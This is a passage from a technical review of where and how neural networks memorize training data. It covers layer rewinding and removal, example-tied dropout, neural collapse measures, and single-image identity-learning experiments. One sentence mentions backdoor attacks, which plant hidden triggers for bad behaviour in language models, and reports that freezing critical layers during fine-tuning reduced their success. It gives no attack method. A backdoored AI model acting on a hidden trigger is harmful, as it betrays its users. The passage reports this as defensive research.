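If the network predicts the false labels again after retraining, the layer was not needed to store them. Failure to recover the labels doesn't prove that the layer was needed, because retraining may have found a different solution. For one layer of the MNIST network, accuracy on the false labels rose above 70% during retraining but ended below 10%. The test also examines one layer at a time, so if two layers store the same information, each will look redundant as long as the other is intact.

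Both sides can be right about what they measured. Prediction depth and the geometry of the clouds show where a false label becomes visible in the activations. An early layer could slightly change an image's activations, and only later layers would turn that change into a different answer. The label would then appear late even though the information behind it was stored earlier. The rewinding results are harder to reconcile, but the experiments differed in architecture, dataset, share of wrong labels and length of training. Stephenson and colleagues also based their claim on recovered test accuracy, while Maini and colleagues based theirs on the false labels.

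### A few neurons in many layers

Maini and colleagues next looked for memorization in individual units, counting each channel of a convolutional layer as one unit. For each of 1,000 clean and 1,000 mislabelled images, they switched off the units that mattered most to the network's answer, one by one, until the answer changed. They favoured units that mattered little for other images. On average, they had to switch off 5.1 units to change the answer for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a clean one. These units were scattered over many layers, in much the same way for both groups.

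A small count doesn't prove that those five units store the example, because the network's prediction may just be less confident, so that any small disturbance changes it. Baldock and colleagues had found that test images with a large prediction depth tend to lie closer to the boundary between classes, and mislabelled training images also have a large prediction depth.

The team therefore tried to decide in advance where memorization would happen. Standard dropout switches off random units during training. In their version, example-tied dropout, some units in each layer are always on, and each training image also has its own small set of units that are on only when the network trains on that image. After training, the researchers switched off all the image-specific units. The table gives accuracy in per cent, again counting the false label as correct for mislabelled images.

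| Dataset | Clean training images, before → after | Mislabelled training images, before → after | Test images, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9 → 90.8 | 99.3 → 3.1 | 79.3 → 82.7 |
| MNIST | 100 → 99.2 | 100 → 0.1 | 99.0 → 99.3 |
| SVHN | 99.9 → 95.8 | 99.6 → 1.4 | 89.5 → 89.6 |

Nearly all the memorized labels disappeared, and test accuracy rose slightly. Most of the clean images that the network no longer fit were unusual, ambiguous or wrongly labelled in the original dataset. According to Feldman's theory, networks have to memorize such examples. With ordinary dropout at a comparable level, the network still fit 99.5% of the false labels on CIFAR-10. The experiment shows that training can confine memorization to chosen units, but not that ordinary training does so.

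The team also repeated the layer tests without false labels, using atypical images that networks tend to get wrong unless they have trained on them, a criterion close to Feldman's leave-one-out measure. Memorization was again spread over many layers. After the team retrained any single layer on typical images only, the network still classified all the atypical ones correctly.

Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025), in *Are all layers created equal: A neural collapse perspective*, returned to the evidence from activations and found that the answer depends on the architecture. They measured how tightly each layer clusters the images of a class relative to the distance between classes. Their number, $\text{NC}_1$, is small when the clusters are tight and far apart. For a network trained on noisy data, they define

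$$\text{memorization ratio at layer } l = \frac{\text{NC}_1 \text{ at layer } l \text{ on clean data}}{\text{NC}_1 \text{ at layer } l \text{ on the noisy training data}}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the layer organizes the noisy data more neatly than the clean data, which they count as memorization. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, the ratio rose from layer to layer. In ResNets it passed 1 in the last layers and was higher in deeper networks. In Swin-Transformers, a family of vision transformers, it stayed below 1 in every layer and was lower in deeper networks. When the researchers distorted the images instead of the labels, the effect of depth reversed, so deeper ResNets memorized less and deeper Swin-Transformers memorized more. In all these cases, memorization by this measure grew towards the output. But the measure describes activations, so it does not show whether earlier layers already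 hold the information.

### Removing and resetting layers in transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, consist of attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Each layer has a skip connection, so researchers can remove it by setting its output to zero. This leaves only the input $x$ and tests whether the network needs the layer's computation at all. Resetting the layer to its initial parameters instead leaves $x + g(x;\theta_d^0)$, which tests whether the network needs what the layer learned.

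Wang and Tu (2020), in *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components*, compared removal with partial rewinding in translation models. They scored each component's importance under rewinding by the smallest $\alpha$ that kept translation quality within a set limit. The two tests mostly agreed. In the decoder, which produces the translation, the self-attention layers mattered least and the feed-forward layers most. But the decoder's lowest feed-forward layers scored high on removal and low on rewinding. Fully resetting them made translations bad, but quality recovered once the weights were moved part of the way back to their trained values. Joint robustness was again limited, as only three or four components could be removed at once without a loss of quality.

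For large language models, researchers have used a milder reset that undoes only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower task. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang had earlier studied this case in image networks in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020). They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet to work on chest X-rays, and found that modules closer to the output were more critical. Because the starting weights are already trained, a layer is robust in this test if its old features still work for the new task.

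Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned each of five language models on five datasets. They then restored groups of neighbouring layers to their weights from before fine-tuning and measured how much the loss rose. Each model's ranking of layers was similar across datasets, with average rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.87. The critical layers, those whose restoration raised the loss most, tended to be where the model's activations changed most from one layer to the next before fine-tuning. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, these were roughly layers 8 to 14. The relation was weak or absent in the base version of the same model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Freezing the critical layers during fine-tuning cut the success rate of backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden trigger for bad behaviour,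 by up to 40%.

Removal experiments are a broader test, because they take away everything a layer does. Zhou and colleagues offer a reason why some layers are dispensable. In deep ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, the classes separated in the early layers, barely separated further in the middle layers, and then separated more near the output. Extra depth mostly lengthened the middle stretch and barely improved accuracy, which was 95.55% for ResNet-50 and 95.58% for ResNet-152. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the same effect explains why other researchers could remove middle layers from large language models with little loss in performance.

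Some middle layers can be critical, however. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports how removing each of the 30 layers of SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, changed its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Removing layer 17 lowered perplexity by 0.6%, while removing layer 11 raised it by 63,419%. Ten layers were redundant and eight were critical, including layers 8 to 11, which are near the middle of the network.

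## Training a network on a single image

Resetting layers shows which parts of a trained network matter, but it doesn't explain why training reached that solution when many others fit the data equally well. In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang and colleagues studied this question with a task small enough that they could name two likely outcomes in advance.

### The task and the measurements

The network receives an image and has to output the same image. The training set is a single handwritten "7" from MNIST, with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Stochastic gradient descent runs for two million steps, without weight decay, to minimize the mean squared difference between the output and input pixels.

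Let $\hat x$ be the training image. The identity function and the constant function that always outputs $\hat x$ both fit it perfectly, as do infinitely many other functions. The researchers made sure that every architecture could represent the identity. For example, ReLU discards negative numbers, but a network can carry the positive and negative parts of each pixel separately and recombine them in the last layer.

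To see which function a network had learned, Zhang and colleagues made test images with a chosen correlation to the "7", from 0 to 1. They added a multiple of $\hat x$ to an image of random pixels and rescaled the result to the same norm as $\hat x$. They then correlated the network's output with the test image, which the identity would return, and with the "7", which the constant function would return. The test images least like the "7" are the most informative, because the two functions return nearly the same output on images that resemble it. Correlation is poor at detecting blur, so the team also inspected the outputs by eye.

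### What one layer learns

For a single fully connected layer without ReLU, the answer is exact. The network computes $f(x) = Wx$, and the gradient of its loss is $(W - I)\,\hat x \hat x^\top$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Every training step therefore changes only how $W$ acts along the direction of $\hat x$. Theorem 1 of the paper follows from this. Split an input into a part $x_\parallel$ parallel to the training image and a part $x_\perp$ perpendicular to it. The trained network returns

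$$f(x) = x_\parallel + W^0 x_\perp$$

where $W^0$ holds the random starting weights. The network returns the parallel part correctly and scrambles the rest.

Take two "pixels", the training point $(1, 0)$ and the starting weights

$$W^0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & -0.2 \\ 0.5 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The input $(2, 3)$ splits into $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$. The trained network returns $(2, 0)$ unchanged, but the starting weights still turn $(0, 3)$ into $(-0.6, 0.3)$, so the output is $(2, 0) + (-0.6, 0.3) = (1.4, 0.3)$. The identity would give $(2, 3)$ and the constant function $(1, 0)$, so the network has learned neither. With 784 pixels, training corrects one direction and leaves the other 783 random, so an image unlike the "7" comes out as noise.

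A single image constrains the weights of a convolutional layer much more than those of a fully connected layer. In the fully connected layer, each output pixel has its own 784 weights, 614,656 in all, and the image provides one equation for each pixel. A 5 × 5 convolutional filter uses the same 25 weights at every position, so the image provides 784 patches, each giving an equation for those weights. A filter with 1 at its centre and 0 elsewhere copies the centre of every patch. If the patches span all 25 dimensions, no other filter fits, so gradient descent must learn the identity exactly.

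Theorem 2 covers the case where the patches span fewer dimensions:

$$\text{mean squared error} \;\le\; \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{m\,(m/C - r)}{C}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of weights, $C$ is the number of colour channels in the image, and $r$ is the number of dimensions that the patches span, which is at most $m/C$. The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. For a grey image and a 5 × 5 filter, $m = 25$ and $C = 1$, so the bound is zero at $r = 25$ and proportional to 125 at $r = 20$. A larger filter raises the bound because it has more weights to determine. A larger image lowers the bound only if it contains new kinds of patch, so adding a border of zeros does not help.

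### The effect of depth

Both theorems cover only one-layer networks. The evidence for deeper networks comes from experiments, in which depth mattered more than size. The table shows what several of the networks output for images other than the "7".

| Network | Weights | Behaviour on other images |
|---|---|---|
| FCN, 1 layer | 614,656 | Mostly noise |
| FCN, 10 layers of 2,048 units | 36,765,696 | Returns the "7" |
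| CNN, 5 layers, 128 channels | 1,235,200 | Returns the input, with flaws at the border |
| CNN, 5 layers, 1,024 channels | 78,694,400 | Returns the input |
| CNN, 14 layers, 128 channels | 4,921,600 | Picks out edges |
| CNN, 20 layers, 128 channels | 7,379,200 | Returns the "7" |
| CNN, 20 layers, 1,024 channels | 471,910,400 | Returns the "7" |

The paper gives different depths at which CNNs stop generalizing. Its abstract puts the limit at 10 layers, while the main text says CNNs learn the identity function fairly accurately up to 5. An appendix says a 7-layer CNN approximates the identity. The change is gradual, so the cutoff depends on how much distortion one accepts. At middle depths, the outputs did not correlate well with either the identity or the constant function.

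FCNs moved towards the constant function at a much shallower depth, with about three hidden layers. Deep FCNs without ReLU did so too, although stacking linear layers doesn't expand the set of functions a network can represent. Depth therefore affects which solution gradient descent reaches, even when the possible solutions stay the same. A linear network without offsets can't return exactly the same image for every input, but it can return multiples of that image, and correlation doesn't measure the difference.

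To find where the CNNs lost information, Zhang and colleagues tried to classify MNIST digits from each layer's output, using an average of the training labels weighted by similarity. In an untrained 20-layer CNN, the random filters blurred the digits so much that the classifier was useless after the sixth layer. In trained CNNs of moderate depth, the classification error rose through the early layers and fell towards the output, so the later layers were recovering what the earlier ones had blurred. Training a 20-layer CNN improved its first few layers slightly, but not enough to connect the input to the output.

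### Growing a "7" from the border

Returning a fixed picture is hard for a CNN. It applies the same filters everywhere, so on a uniformly grey input it computes the same value at every position except at the border, where the filters overlap the padding of zeros around the image. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the 20-layer CNN starts from this difference at the border and builds the "7" inwards over its last several layers. When they gave it larger images than it had trained on, the pattern it produced changed smoothly and kept its position relative to the corners. When they fed test patterns straight into the upper ten layers, those layers alone began to construct a "7".

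This mechanism also limits what shallow CNNs can do. A 5 × 5 filter reaches two pixels in each direction, so after five layers the border's influence extends ten pixels inwards. On a grey input, the 8 × 8 square in the middle would still come out uniform, with no part of a "7" in it. A 5-layer CNN therefore cannot compute the constant function for every input, which partly explains its success with the identity. The border can affect every pixel only if the network has at least seven layers. The 7-layer CNN still came close to the identity, so it is better evidence of an inductive bias.

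The results for larger filters fit this account. Zhang and colleagues trained 5-layer CNNs with filters from 5 × 5 to 57 × 57. The outputs grew blurrier as the filters grew, and with filters that covered the whole image the networks tended towards the constant function. A 29 × 29 filter lets the border influence the centre in a single layer. Theorem 2 also predicts worse results for large filters, though only for one-layer networks. Smaller training images, which supply fewer patches, also strengthened the tendency towards the constant function.

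### Channels, starting weights and skip connections

Five-layer CNNs with three channels often lost the centre of test images, although two channels are enough in principle to carry a grey image through a ReLU network. They reproduced the training image correctly, so lack of capacity was not the problem. The researchers suspected unlucky starting weights, an effect that averages out when there are many channels. With 1,024 channels, the network had about 26 million weights in each middle layer and still showed no sign of overfitting.

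Shallow CNNs tended towards the identity under every standard weight initialization, but the quality varied. Xavier initialization gave results much like the default, although CNNs needed more layers to learn a good-looking identity. Kaiming initialization, whose variance is twice Xavier's when a layer has equal numbers of inputs and outputs, left heavy artefacts. Networks trained with plain gradient descent, Adam and several other optimizers all fitted the "7" but behaved very differently on other images.

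Skip connections pushed FCNs strongly towards the identity, as one would expect, since the input passes straight through if the blocks add nothing. Even so, the outputs became noisier with depth. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, studied why training does not simply leave such blocks idle. They trained linear residual networks on a stream of fresh examples whose targets were the inputs plus random noise. With two layers and a single number as input, the network computes $a_2 a_1 x$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the total effects of each layer, including its skip connection. Any pair with $a_2 a_1 = 1$ gives the identity, but the average squared size of the gradient differs:

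$$4\left(a_1^2 + \frac{1}{a_1^2}\right)$$

This is 8 when both layers multiply by 1, and 17 when one multiplies by 2 and the other by ½. Because stochastic gradient descent takes finite, noisy steps, it drifts towards pairs with small gradients, here $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$. With larger inputs and uneven noise, it no longer favours blocks that do nothing. If one direction has 16 times the noise variance of another, the first layer stretches that direction twice as much as the other, and the last layer undoes the stretch. All these solutions compute the identity, so none is memorization in the sense of *Identity Crisis*. But they show that adding a skip connection doesn't determine what the layers around it learn.

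### Why depth favours the constant function

Vanishing gradients may contribute to deeper networks' tendency to learn the constant function, but they do not seem to explain it fully. Gradients can shrink as they pass back through many layers, so that the lower layers hardly learn and the upper layers fit the "7" without useful information about the input. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each layer's weights changed during training, relative to their initial size. Lower layers changed less in deeper networks, but in the CNNs they did change. In an FCN with 11 hidden layers, the lowest five barely changed, but FCNs with only three hidden layers already tended towards the constant function without this problem. A 20-layer CNN also learned the identity when trained on all 60,000 MNIST training images, so its depth did not make this impossible.

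This rules out a complete loss of gradients as the general cause, but not a milder version in which the upper layers learn faster and fit the single image before the lower ones have adapted. In most of the networks, the top layer had changed much more than the others.

Jiang and Pehlevan (2020), in *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders*, derived the collapse for extremely wide FCNs. In that limit, training moves each weight only slightly, and the trained function has a simple form:

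$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \frac{K(x, \hat x)}{K(\hat x, \hat x)}\,\big(\hat x - f_0(\hat x)\big)$$

Here $f_0$ is the untrained network, and $K(x, \hat x)$ measures how strongly a training step on $\hat x$ affects the output for $x$. Training fully corrects the output for $\hat x$, and the fraction determines how much of that correction carries over to $x$. For one linear layer, $K$ is proportional to the dot product of the two inputs, and the formula reduces to Theorem 1. In a deep network of sigmoid units, which squash each sum into the range from 0 to 1, every random layer makes different inputs more alike. The fraction then approaches 1 and $f_0$ gives nearly the same output for every input, so the trained network's output for other inputs is also close to $\hat x$.

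The derivation matches the behaviour of deep FCNs, but the networks Zhang and colleagues trained used ReLU and had finite widths. It also fails when there are several training examples, because a network that treats all inputs alike cannot fit different targets. It does not explain why CNNs of intermediate depth detect edges, either.

A different theory concerns rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which a function's output can vary. The identity on 784 pixels has rank 784 and a constant function has rank 0. Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, considered the smallest squared norm of the weights with which an FCN can represent a function. As the number of layers grows, this squared norm divided by the number of layers approaches a value between two definitions of the function's rank. This happens because most layers of a very deep network pass information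 along, and each direction they preserve adds to the squared norm of every such layer's weights. With one training image, a constant function fits the data without preserving any direction, so it is the solution that needs the smallest weight norm.

The theory applies when training penalizes large weights or uses certain classification losses, and the single-image experiments did neither. It predicts which solution is optimal, not whether gradient descent will find it. Simulations in *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) address that question more directly, though for a simplified model of classification. With 16 classes, the effective rank of the model's average outputs fell from 15 to 4 as depth increased, and larger starting weights raised it. Jacot also argues that deeper networks can recover the true rank when given more training examples, which is consistent with the 20-layer CNN's success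 with 60,000 images.

### More than one image

*Identity Crisis* defines memorization as learning a constant function, which is exact only for one training example because no constant function can fit two or three different images. When trained on two or three, deep networks reproduced each training image correctly and returned mixtures of them for other inputs. This looks like memorization, but the researchers had no reference function to measure it against. The main pattern from single-image training also held for other digits and for single colour photographs from CIFAR-10.

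The architectures still differed when trained on more data. With all 60,000 images, FCNs with 1 and 10 layers reproduced new digits and blends of digits but failed on other patterns. An extension of Theorem 1 suggests that the one-layer network failed because it is correct only on inputs that can be built by adding and scaling training images. Of the three architectures compared in this test, only the 20-layer CNN learned a reasonable approximation of the identity function beyond digits.

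Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders*, studied networks trained to reproduce up to a thousand images, using a definition of memorization that applies to any number of images. They repeatedly fed a network's output back in as its next input. A training example is an attractor if inputs near it converge to it. For instance, a function that halves the distance to a training value of 3 takes 7 to 5, then 4, then 3.5. In a 7-layer FCN trained on 100 MNIST digits, test images converged almost exclusively to training images. A 14-layer FCN trained on 20 digits turned arbitrary images into training images in a single step, much as the deepest FCNs of Zhang and colleagues returned the "7". *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler, 2019) reports a proof that autoencoders trained on a single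 example store it as an attractor.

The 2018 paper also confirms that convolution makes memorization harder. A linear CNN with 3 × 3 filters needs at least 27 layers to memorize arbitrary 28 × 28 images, however many filters each layer has, because information must travel from one edge of the image to the opposite edge. A stricter count raises the minimum to more than 68,000 layers. Nonlinear CNNs evidently memorize with far fewer, so the linear theory explains why depth is necessary but not how many layers a nonlinear CNN needs.

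Radhakrishnan and colleagues disagree that memorization and generalization are opposite ends of a scale. They proved that a two-layer ReLU network can approximate the identity function arbitrarily closely on typical data while every training example remains an attractor. The network only has to pull inputs toward each example within a tiny region around it. A network can therefore store its training images and still generalize, unlike one that returns the "7" for every input.

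Their analysis of starting weights is consistent with Theorem 1. If the two-pixel network above had started from zero, its output would have been $(2, 0)$, a multiple of the training point. Large random starting weights would have added enough noise to hide that multiple.

Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020), in *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, found a related effect in ordinary image classification. They trained two-layer networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, changing only the spread $\sigma$ of the first layer's starting weights. With a sine function in place of ReLU, a large enough $\sigma$ gave perfect training accuracy and test accuracy no better than guessing. For two images $x$ and $x'$, the expected similarity of their hidden activations is at most proportional to

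$$e^{-\sigma^2 \lVert x - x' \rVert^2 / 2}$$

At a distance of 1, this factor is 0.61 for $\sigma = 1$ and about four millionths for $\sigma = 5$. At $\sigma = 5$, the network therefore treats every image as unrelated to every other, so learning the label of one image doesn't help it predict the label of another. With ReLU, test accuracy also fell, but not to chance. Mehta and colleagues call the extreme case memorization, but it resembles the noisy one-layer FCN more than the deep networks that return the "7", because its answers are right on the training data and arbitrary elsewhere.

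Greater depth can also worsen performance in ordinary classification. In *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2020) trained ResNets of up to 100 layers on half of CIFAR-10. All of them fitted the training images perfectly, but test loss fell and then rose as depth increased, whereas greater width kept lowering it. The team had no difficulty training the deep networks, which is again evidence against a simple failure of optimization. The effect of depth may vary by architecture, though. With random labels, Zhou, Jiang and Zhu found more memorization in deeper ResNets but less in deeper Swin-Transformers.
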